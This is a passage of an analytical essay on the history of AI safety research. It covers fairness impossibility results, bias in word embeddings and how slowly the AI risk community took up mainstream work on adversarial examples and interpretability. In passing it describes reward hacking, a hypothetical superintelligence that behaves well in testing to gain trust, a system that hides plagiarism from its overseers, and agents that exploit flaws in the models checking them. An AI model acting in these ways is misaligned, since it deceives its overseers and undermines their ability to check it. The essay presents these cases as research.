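| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

If the program equalized the false positive rates while keeping PPV at 0.6, its false negative rates would be very unequal. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17%, it would have to miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the other group. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable.

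Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are themselves probabilities, with no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
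- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Call the average score of reoffenders y and that of everyone else x. Under the balance conditions, these are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, or x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y).

For a base rate of 0.5, this gives x = 1 − y. For a base rate of 0.3, it gives x ≈ 0.43 · (1 − y). The two equations hold together only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the scores predict perfectly. The conditions can also be met if the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can be approximately met only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

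Neither result determines which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." She pointed out that the harm from unequal error rates depends on how people use the scores. If a higher-risk score added ten months to a sentence, then at ProPublica's false positive rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 10 × (0.4485 − 0.2345) ≈ 2.1 months more than white defendants. But federal courts use another risk score partly to decide who needs support after a conviction, and there a higher score can benefit the defendant.

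### Bias in word vectors

Fairness research became more relevant to deep learning when it began to study language. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, typically 300, which an algorithm learns from the words that often appear near it. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, and differences between the lists often capture relationships. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The common algorithms for making embeddings were not deep networks, but many systems for search, translation and other language tasks used the embeddings they produced.

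Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that arithmetic on word vectors reproduced stereotypes. With vectors trained on Google News articles, it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They generated 150 pairs of words related in the same way as "she" and "he" and showed each pair to ten paid workers in the United States. At least five of the ten judged 29 of the pairs to be stereotypes, such as nurse and surgeon. Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that a search engine using word vectors like these could rank a male computer science student's page above an otherwise identical page for a woman.

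Their remedy starts by finding a gender direction g. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found the single direction that best accounted for all ten. For every word that should be neutral, they removed the part of its vector w that lies along g and rescaled the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) ÷ ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

Suppose vectors had only three numbers, the first representing the gender direction, and "nurse" were (0.6, 0.8, 0). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1, 0). A further step placed the two words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at equal distances from every neutral word. Afterward, workers judged only 6% of the generated pairs to be stereotypes, down from 19%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

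Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, looked for a wider range of associations. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant". In place of reaction time, they used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The association of a word w with a set of words A (pleasant ones, say) rather than a set B (unpleasant ones) is

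s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

To compare two sets of target words X and Y, such as flowers and insects, the test computes

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words.

"Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases" (Caliskan et al., 2017) introduced a test for whether word embeddings contain associations that psychologists had documented in people, such as the association of women's names with family. Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to an existing embedding trained on 840 billion words and word fragments from the web, and found every association they looked for.

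| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male terms, arts with female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because one measures variation among people and the other variation among words. Some of the associations were also accurate. Across 50 occupations in the United States, the link between an occupation's vector and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. An embedding can therefore describe a society correctly and still be a bad basis for sorting job applications. The team's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora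 necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), argued from this that no algorithm can remove prejudice without knowledge of the society in question, because prejudice differs from other learned associations in the harm it does.

Later researchers found problems with the test. Because it reports only a difference between two sets of words, it can hide what each set is associated with. Caliskan and colleagues had found an effect size of 1.21 for associating young people's names with pleasant words and old people's names with unpleasant words, but *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that both sets of names are closer to the pleasant words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

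The debiasing method had a more serious weakness. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) agreed that it removed the gender direction perfectly, but argued that the direction was only an indicator of bias. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from the original embedding and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using any gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words with known biases, and it predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was higher, at 96.5%, for a different method that tried to confine gender to a single number in each vector during training.

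The three-number example shows how this happens. If "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), its cosine with "nurse" is 0.87. After debiasing, "nurse" is (0, 1, 0) and "receptionist" is (0, 0.8, 0.6), and their cosine is still 0.80. Neither word is now closer to "she" than to "he", but they remain close to each other and to other jobs with the same stereotype. A program that screens résumés could learn from such clusters alone to prefer men. Bolukbasi and colleagues had described this indirect bias, noting that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". They reported promising examples of improvement but did not measure how much indirect bias remained.

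Bias in chat models is also hard to measure. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that scores on BBQ, a test of bias, correlate with reasoning ability more closely than scores on other bias tests do. A better BBQ score may therefore mean that a model reads questions more carefully, while its associations stay the same.

### Specification or justice

The AI risk community worried about how to specify what people want from a system, and some of this work looks like an early case of that problem. Caliskan and colleagues recommended "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior" and gave mathematical fairness criteria as one way to do it. Dwork and colleagues' measure of similarity is a specification of that sort, and they saw that choosing the measure was harder than computing the classifier. Debiased word vectors met the stated definition of fairness without achieving its purpose, much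 like the game-playing program that exploits a glitch.

Fairness testing and safety testing also share a limitation. Hardt and colleagues proved that predictions and outcomes alone cannot always distinguish fair systems from unfair ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers consider a model's behavior insufficient evidence of safety, because a capable agent might deceive its testers and because some kinds of discrimination depend on *how* an algorithm reaches its answers. To detect either problem, researchers would need to look inside the model.

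The objection to counting fairness research as safety-relevant is that it concerns justice between groups of people and has little to do with controlling a machine. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the same difference between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions that reproduce historical inequality, and ask whose interests the objective serves. Roytburg and Miller consider the two views complementary.

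COMPAS supports the objection to treating fairness as a specification problem. Nobody had lost control of the program, and both sides could state exactly what they wanted from it, but their demands were incompatible. A perfectly obedient system would not have resolved the disagreement. Word vectors fit the description better, because researchers agreed on the aim and found that their formula had not captured it. But the people who wrote the formula also applied it, whereas the AI risk community feared a system that would search for gaps in a formula by itself.

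The conflict between fairness criteria shrinks as predictions improve and would vanish if they were perfect, whereas a badly specified goal becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. But even if a system predicted arrests perfectly, people would still have to decide whether arrests were the right thing to predict.

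## When AI risk researchers began to use this work

A third view of the lag is that mainstream researchers produced relevant work soon after 2012 and the AI risk community was late to use it. Later work fits this view. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues named four problems that were ready for safety researchers to work on. Two of them, withstanding hazards ("robustness") and identifying hazards ("monitoring"), cover much of what mainstream researchers had begun to study by 2014. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both that list and, five years earlier, *Concrete Problems*. *Concrete Problems* gave adversarial examples only a few sentences.

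One way to test this view is to check which mainstream papers the risk community cited in the agendas and surveys it published before 2017. Citations differ in importance, so here a *mention* is a citation in a list or a research question, a *use* makes the cited finding part of an argument or a proposal, and an *extension* adds new experiments or proofs.

### The agendas of 2014 and 2015

According to Taylor and colleagues, MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, written by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, focused heavily on a general theory of reasoning systems that reliably pursue a given set of objectives. Soares and Fallenstein also named the problem of "inductive ambiguity identification", which means getting a system to notice when its training examples leave a question open. MIRI therefore had a name for what went wrong with the tank network before mainstream researchers had published much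 on how deep networks handle unfamiliar inputs.

The Future of Life Institute's agenda followed in January 2015, together with an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), as the agenda was titled, divided technical work on robust AI into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity means making sure that a system with those properties doesn't behave in unwanted ways. Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system, and control means keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

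Much of the early mainstream work would have fitted this scheme. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted that a proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the behavior satisfies ψ". Such a system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, φ is false if designers assume a classifier will see only photographs and it is given a picture of static. Adversarial examples fit the definition of security even better, but the security section dealt with bugs in ordinary software and with using machine learning to detect intruders and malware, and did not discuss attacks on machine-learning systems themselves.

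The agenda has 95 references. Three, all from 2006 to 2010, are about verifying neural networks, and none is about adversarial examples, visualization or fairness criteria. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked how a system's learned concepts would carry over to radically new contexts, wrote that "little work has been done on this topic" and cited only a paper by Tegmark. Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples was then thirteen months old, and those by Nguyen and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues had appeared a month earlier. The remark is defensible because a slightly altered photograph is hardly a radically new context, though Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images come close to one. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) reissued the agenda after its publication in *AI Magazine*, they kept the remark and the three works on verification, and added nothing on adversarial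 examples or visualization.

The institute also compiled a longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which repeats much of the agenda and adds lists of possible projects. The undated survey is probably from about January 2015, since it cites a web page accessed that month and encourages potential grantees to propose other topics. Its 137 references include Szegedy and colleagues' paper. In a list of questions about agent design, the survey proposes analyzing how the "discontinuity/instability" of deep learning could affect deep reinforcement learning, what new risks could result, and how easily they could be reduced. It also suggests a safety mechanism that requires an agent to have at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before it decides what the situation is.

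This is only a mention, but it specifically connects a weakness of image classifiers with the behavior of agents. The cited paper had already shown a flaw in the suggested mechanism. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so two similar networks would often make the same mistake. For the mechanism to work, the perspectives would have to differ much more than two networks trained on the same data do.

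Interpretability is a different case, because the survey treats the subject as important but doesn't cite the mainstream research on it. One section describes a hypothetical superintelligent system with alien goals that behaves well in a sealed test environment to gain trust. Being able to read the system's beliefs and goals from outside might then matter even more than keeping it sealed. On how well such inspection scales, the survey cites a 2013 post on MIRI's website, but not Zeiler and Fergus or Simonyan and colleagues, whose methods for looking inside deep networks had been public for more than a year.

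Tegmark, János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed to both the institute's documents, so it is quite possible that someone who worked on the shorter agenda knew of adversarial examples and left them out. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also gave feedback on the shorter agenda.

Two informal works appeared in 2015, between these documents and the agendas of the following year. On June 24, Steinhardt posted an essay on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety, and Paul Christiano wrote a series of posts that year called *AI Control*. Amodei and colleagues credit both with inspiring parts of *Concrete Problems*.

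### The agendas of 2016

Olah announced *Concrete Problems* in June 2016 in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion of AI safety hypothetical and speculative, and wrote that the paper was meant to "ground concerns in real machine learning research".

The clearest example is the paper's section on reward hacking, which occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. One of several causes Amodei and colleagues listed is that rewards often depend on abstract concepts that a neural network may have to learn. They cited Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues to show that such a network can be fooled, and added that an agent could exploit a learned reward if it is far too high in even one direction. Adversarial examples are relevant to wrong goals because of this fragility in the networks that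 score an agent's behavior. Amodei and colleagues also proposed adversarial training as a partial remedy, possibly combined with networks that track the uncertainty in their own weights. They warned that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking. For example, better vision would not stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes.

This counts as a use by the definitions above, and it came two and a half years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper. Ian Goodfellow was among the people thanked for helpful discussions.

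For unfamiliar data, Amodei and colleagues relied mostly on statistics and econometrics. One method they reviewed is importance weighting. Let p₀ be the distribution of inputs in training and p* the distribution in use. If the relation between an input x and its label y stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), engineers can give each training example the weight

p*(x) / p₀(x)

and estimate how the model will perform in its new setting. Suppose 10% of the training photographs show night scenes, but half of the photographs will do so in use. Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each daytime photograph a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. If the training data contain no night scenes at all, the calculation requires dividing by zero. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the weights become unreliable unless the two distributions are close. They also noted that nobody can test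 the assumption about labels, so a system could fail without anyone noticing.

They also described ways to estimate a model's error rate on new data that nobody has labeled. A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)².

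If they agree on 82% of the new inputs and do better than guessing, a must be 0.9. This assumes their errors are independent, which is doubtful for adversarial examples because they transfer between networks.

Deep learning research on the same problem played a smaller part. Nguyen and colleagues' paper, which gave examples of misplaced confidence, appears only in a list of related work on security. But Amodei and colleagues suggested using Gal and Ghahramani's uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning methods that avoid risk, and they proposed building a speech recognizer whose confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech. The agenda soon influenced deep learning research in turn. Four months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel cited it and tested error detection on noisy speech.

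Amodei and colleagues only mentioned interpretability and fairness in their agenda. Two of the four works they listed under "transparency" were by Olah, who also co-wrote the agenda, so the list is weak evidence that the risk community had taken up other people's work. The six works they listed on fairness included Dwork and colleagues' paper on treating similar people similarly. Amodei and colleagues expected fruitful overlap with fairness research but did not describe any.

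Taylor et al. published MIRI's machine-learning agenda in July 2016. It covered more of the mainstream literature, although MIRI had announced its machine-learning program only that spring. They cited Goodfellow et al. and Nguyen et al. for the claim that neural networks are "notoriously overconfident" and so don't detect ambiguous cases, and credited Gal and Ghahramani with recent progress.

They were most interested in "Knows What It Knows" learning, which had stronger guarantees. The system keeps every hypothesis that still fits its data and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it asks a person. In the tank story, one hypothesis might be that the user cares about the type of tank, and another that the user cares about brightness. The two disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the system asks. If one of the hypotheses is right, and certain other conditions hold,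 the system makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. Efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, so Taylor and colleagues proposed extending the approach to richer ones such as neural networks. Five months later, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind used disagreement among several deep networks as a warning sign, but their method had no such guarantee.

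Adversarial examples were more important to the agenda's section on "conservative concepts". Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell 10,000 screwdrivers from 10,000 other objects, and then tell a system to make whatever the classifier is most confident is a screwdriver. The result may be extremely small or otherwise bizarre, because the training data contained few of the odd objects that such a search finds. Taylor and colleagues cited Goodfellow and colleagues for finding this weakness. Taylor and colleagues did not think that adversarial training solved it, because people would have to label many strange objects correctly, and neural networks trained this way still had adversarial examples. They also considered compressing each object to its most important features before making new ones, but suspected that the network doing the compressing might have adversarial examples too.

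AI risk researchers cited mainstream interpretability research when discussing how humans could oversee AI systems. A system trained to write novels might plagiarize one and reword it so well that even a person more intelligent than the system could not detect the plagiarism. An overseer who could see how the system produced the text would be more likely to detect it. Taylor and colleagues listed work by Simonyan and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus, and Mahendran and Vedaldi among "preliminary techniques" for seeing inside networks, and described LIME as a way to explain individual answers. They doubted that LIME and similar methods, which treat the system as a black box, would work for highly capable systems.

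For further research, Taylor and colleagues proposed following Christiano's suggestion of training a system to produce a report with each action, such as a list of the books that a story borrows from. This proposal did not build on any of the interpretability tools they mentioned. They gave more weight to TAMER, Knox and Stone's method of training agents through human approval, treating it as an early framework for the kind of agent they had in mind. They did not cite any of the fairness criteria.

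### How long each strand waited

For each strand, the table shows the time from the first paper to its first citation in the 2015 and 2016 documents, and to its first use.

| Strand | First paper | First citation | Wait | First use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, about January 2015 | 13 months | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 30 months |
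| Interpretability | Zeiler and Fergus, November 2013 | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 31 months | None by July 2016 | – |
| Reliability | Nguyen and colleagues, December 2014 | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 18 months | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 18 months |
| Fairness | Dwork and colleagues, April 2011 | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | 62 months | None by July 2016 | – |

The figure for fairness is the least informative, because Dwork and colleagues' paper came out before AlexNet and was not about deep learning. For interpretability, the table counts a citation of any work in the strand. Taylor and colleagues were the first AI risk researchers to cite Zeiler and Fergus's own paper, one month later.

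Almost all the delays between a paper's appearance and its citation by AI risk researchers end in the same two months in the summer of 2016, so their length depends mostly on how old each paper was by then. Taylor and colleagues cited LIME five months after it appeared, and Amodei and colleagues cited Papernot and colleagues' attack on online classifiers after four. Researchers who were slow to find relevant papers would probably have missed these two. The delays seem to have come more from the scarcity of risk agendas about machine learning before 2016 than from researchers being slow to hear about new work.

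The dates are also upper limits. If MIRI's 2014 agenda, Steinhardt's essay or one of Christiano's posts drew on a mainstream paper, AI risk researchers began using that strand of work earlier. Steinhardt's essay alone could cut the time to the first use of adversarial examples from 30 months to 18. People had also presumably read some of these papers long before they cited them.

### The lag under three rules

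The overall lag is measured from December 2012, when the AlexNet paper appeared. Measuring from the contest that autumn would add about two months to every figure.

| Counting rule | What ends the lag | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First relevant mainstream paper | Zeiler and Fergus on visualization, or Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples | November or December 2013 | 11 or 12 months |
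| First citation in a risk-community document | *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* | About January 2015 | 25 months |
| First experimental paper by risk-motivated researchers | Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences | June 2017 | 54 months |

The longest lag is nearly five times the shortest, although all three rules refer to the same few years of research. The first paper on adversarial examples appeared after 12 months. A risk-community document mentioned it 13 months later, an agenda used it in an argument 17 months after that, and Christiano and colleagues' experiments followed after another 12. On this count, 42 of the 54 months passed after relevant research was available, which supports the view that the main delay was in using it.

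However, the last step belongs to a different line of research, because Christiano and colleagues extended TAMER and similar work on human feedback, not research on adversarial examples. TAMER dates from 2008, so AI risk researchers took even longer than calculated to extend that part of the mainstream literature.

Each rule can also be made stricter or looser. If the first mainstream paper must state an aim of preventing harm, the 2013 papers no longer qualify, but the LIME paper does because it warns about unexamined predictions. The lag is then at most 38 months. If the second rule requires that the work be used in a risk agenda, not just mentioned, the lag under that rule rises from 25 months to 42.

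The rule about experiments is the most sensitive to interpretation, because it depends on who counts as risk-motivated. Christiano and colleagues stated their motive, which makes their paper the safest choice. But Steinhardt and Percy Liang had written a paper on estimating error rates without labels by June 2016, when Amodei and colleagues cited it. If Steinhardt's concern about AI risk qualifies the paper, and its methods count as deep learning research, the lag is at most 42 months. Counting Olah's work on *Inceptionism* in June 2015 would shorten it to 30, although that post was about understanding image classifiers. Requiring mainstream papers to state a safety aim could therefore give a longer lag than counting any experiment by someone who later worked on AI risk.

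## Why they were slow to use it

Most of the AI risk community's citations of mainstream work date from the summer of 2016, when its researchers first wrote agendas about machine learning. Participants and later observers have suggested that MIRI had planned to do something else or had misjudged which kind of AI would succeed, that researchers expected companies to fix the flaws of neural networks, and that some worried that helping would speed AI up. They also note that the AI risk community was very small and rarely worked with mainstream researchers. Several of these reasons can be true at once, but they have different implications for which strands of mainstream work the community should have taken up first.

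### A plan with little use for image classifiers

In October 2013, weeks before the first papers on visualizing and fooling large deep networks, five people met to debate MIRI's plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Luke Muehlhauser, its director, defended the plans, while Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt had doubts. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript.

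Yudkowsky wanted to gather people who could solve the theoretical problems of building a safe AI, and he did not expect to pass the results on to others. He never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" in thirty years' time with findings that would make its system safe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can.) He doubted that anyone could add safety to a powerful system afterward, so the builders would need to take it seriously from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different design from the outset because they need guarantees.

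Someone with this plan had little reason to study the mistakes of an image classifier. Amodei raised almost exactly that case when he asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system inside a safe AI if Google had built it with neural networks and it was as good as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to, if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs. He was much more nervous about parts that choose actions, especially actions that rewrite the system's own code.

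His reason was that observation can correct false beliefs but not bad values. If a system believes that objects fall upward, its predictions fail, and the parts that still work can detect the error. A system with a drastically wrong picture of the world would therefore either correct it or stop working. But if a tenth of its goals are wrong, no observation contradicts them.

This was a considered reason to ignore adversarial examples, two months before they were named. It fails if a system has to learn its goals, because an error in the learned network is then an error about values. Steinhardt came close to this objection in the meeting. He said that if a system must infer what it should care about, anything that damages that inference could also damage its other beliefs. Yudkowsky repeated that experience would correct only the beliefs.

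Two of Yudkowsky's other worries gave him reason to welcome some of the coming research. He called one of them context change. For example, an AI whose goal is to produce smiles passes 10,000 tests while it is weak, because it can then only produce smiles by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything with smiley faces. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees as long as new cases came from the same source as the tests, but a superintelligent system would face cases that did not. Mainstream researchers soon began to measure a milder form of this problem by testing how classifiers behave on unfamiliar inputs.

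He also worried that programmers would not understand what they had built. He argued that the less they could see inside a system, the more ways it could fail without warning. Zeiler and Fergus published their pictures a month later, but MIRI did not cite them until July 2016. MIRI's plan therefore explains its indifference to misclassified photographs better than its neglect of interpretability.

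### The defense of theory

MIRI's supporters still defend the decision to put theory first. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, recalls in his retrospective *What just happened?* (2026) that Nate Soares of MIRI described the institute's research in 2015 as "deconfusion". Soares said it was guided by the question of what people could not solve even if the challenge were much simpler. Yudkowsky had said in 2013, for example, that someone who doesn't know how an ideal theorem-proving program would work with unlimited computing power is in a poor position to build a practical one.

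The argument for this approach is that deep theories hold far outside the conditions in which people discovered them. Newton's laws, for example, apply to both planets and cannonballs. A correct theory of what it means for a system to have goals would likewise apply to any network, while a safety method tuned to the networks of 2014 might stop working on later ones.

Critics reply that intelligence may be too messy to have laws like those of physics. They add that in many fields the engineering came first, as steam engines came before thermodynamics, though James Watt's improved engine drew on Joseph Black's research on heat. A more practical criticism is that the mathematics of agent foundations, however admirable, may not help with the systems that companies are now building.

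Ngo grants that events have vindicated the view that people could get close to AGI without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. But he argues that MIRI and Paul Christiano both overlooked the possibility that, even if companies build AGI from neural networks nobody understands well, other people could use a theory of intelligence to make it safe.

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) argues that the risk community should have paid less attention to the ontology, or set of basic concepts, of mainstream machine learning, whereas the usual complaint is that the community was slow. He also argues that Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, were wrong to push for more attention to it. He does see some benefits in contact, because mainstream researchers made people in the risk community more precise and better informed about existing literature.

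The community missed those benefits by not using the early papers. Ngo's argument supports developing unusual ideas in private for a while, but people at MIRI could have read about adversarial examples without giving up those ideas. A theorist who wanted a system to recognize ambiguity could have used the 2014 results on confident errors as test cases.

### A wrong forecast

Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to matter much. He thought approaches unlike both neural networks and older, rule-based AI would reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which relied on deep networks, beat one of the world's best Go players. MIRI announced its machine-learning program two months later.

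This explanation fits the dates well. People who expect a different technology to win have little reason to study how the current one fails. It also explains why so many citations came at once, because all the research on deep networks became relevant when the forecast changed.

In the 2013 transcript, however, Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So at least one of MIRI's leaders expected something like machine learning to produce AGI first, but still favored a different design because he thought it would be safer.

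MIRI was in effect making a second bet, which did not depend on neural networks failing. It judged that nobody was likely to make deep learning safe in time, so it looked for a kind of AI that would be easier to control. It thought the search would probably fail but was worth trying because success would be so valuable. With made-up numbers, a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth more than a 40% chance of reducing its probability by a tenth, since 0.4 × 0.1 is only 0.04. The comparison assumes that someone would build the safer system before others built a dangerous one.

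The success of deep learning refuted Yudkowsky's original forecast, but not the judgment that deep networks are too hard to make safe, and MIRI has remained pessimistic. That judgment makes the neglect of the 2013 and 2014 papers harder to understand, because a pessimist about neural networks could have cited the papers as evidence, as Taylor and colleagues eventually did in 2016.

The risk community's forecasts look poor in hindsight, but so do those of many people who were building deep learning. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a talk there in 2019 arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at the company except Shane Legg, one of its founders, had much sympathy for this view.

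### Expecting industry to fix it

A small research group can reasonably leave a problem to others who are already paid to solve it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, describes how this happened with adversarial examples. According to the paper, the safety community often assumed that the problem would go away as systems became more capable and general.

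The same belief appears in the 2013 conversation. Steinhardt said that a system that could not cope with changes in its surroundings would not work, as well as being unsafe. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe system has to work, but said that a system could work without being safe. When Steinhardt said that developers had strong incentives to specify goals well, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, and Steinhardt knew of nobody. Both men expected ordinary progress to fix false beliefs, but they disagreed about whether it would also fix goals.

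FAR.AI's main evidence against the assumption comes from KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. FAR.AI's researchers trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Training the adversary took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo chooses moves partly by searching possible continuations, and it is already far better than people when it searches 2,048 positions per move. A later version of the adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Go should have favored the defender, because a Go program's whole purpose is to withstand an opponent.

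The weakness matters for safety because many plans use one AI system to train or check another, and the system in training may exploit the other's errors. FAR.AI rated the risk of this high for methods based on learned rewards, but only low to medium for systems trained to imitate people, because imitation training does not reward a system for fooling another.

It also gave rough odds on when researchers would solve adversarial robustness well enough that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

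| When researchers solve it | FAR.AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

These are opinions, including the estimate of an 80% chance that ordinary progress would be too slow. Despite that estimate, FAR.AI did not conclude that large numbers of safety researchers should move into robustness. It did not consider robustness very neglected, because mainstream researchers already gave it so much attention, and it was more hopeful about safety methods that still work when their parts have flaws.

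It was therefore a mistake to assume that mainstream researchers would solve the problem, but more reasonable to assume that they were already trying. The second assumption fits 2023 better than 2014, when few people studied adversarial examples in deep networks. Neither assumption explains why the risk community didn't read the work, since people who leave a problem to others need to know how much progress those others are making.

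### The fear of speeding AI up

Some people concerned about AI risk also worried that research on existing networks would make dangerous systems arrive sooner. The early papers gave them some reason to worry. Zeiler and Fergus had used their visualizations of a network to build a more accurate one, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced their network's error rate on unaltered images of handwritten digits.

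A theorem from 2017 gave the worry a sharper form. Justin Gilmer and others considered a toy problem in which every input is a point on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. They proved that if a classifier gets even a small share of the points wrong, an error lies very close to a typical point. The best arrangement puts all the errors together in one cap. On a sphere of radius 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins a distance of only about

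2.3 ÷ √d

from the equator, and in high dimensions almost all points lie near the equator. For d = 10,000 the distance is 0.023, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. On this problem, once the errors are in the best arrangement, the only way to move them farther away is to make fewer of them. Research on robustness and research on accuracy would then be hard to separate, and a person who wanted to avoid advancing AI would have to avoid both.

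By the same calculation, improving accuracy alone probably won't bring robustness soon. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, increases the distance to the errors only to 3.1 ÷ √d, or 0.031. Either conclusion may not hold for photographs, because they are not points on a sphere.

Making classifiers of real images more robust has usually made them less accurate. Notes from an October 2016 gathering, the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* (2016), already suggest that there might be "some kind of No Free Lunch theorem" behind the trade-off. FAR.AI later called it a "robustness tax". Its example is a 2022 classifier designed to resist small changes to images, which correctly labelled 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. Ordinary models had reached that level four years earlier. A developer racing to build the most capable system would gain little from such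 a method.

The fear was better founded for learning from human feedback. According to *What just happened?*, people preferred the answers of an OpenAI language model with 1.3 billion parameters that was trained with such feedback to those of one with 175 billion that was trained without it. Ngo counts this research among safety researchers' contributions to ChatGPT and to the race that followed. Christiano, who helped start the research, has argued that feedback was not very important to ChatGPT's success.

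Yet human feedback was the first part of the mainstream literature that risk-motivated researchers extended with their own experiments. They held back most from adversarial robustness, which was probably less useful to companies. Ngo also doesn't think that the aim of advancing safety faster than capabilities had much influence on MIRI's choice of research. The fear of advancing capabilities may have influenced individuals, but it doesn't explain well what the community as a whole took up.

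### Distance on both sides

Many mainstream researchers did not want to hear about catastrophic risk. Some deep learning researchers discounted Stuart Russell's warnings because they associated him with an older style of AI. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in deep learning, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By about 2016, open mockery was giving way to polite indifference.

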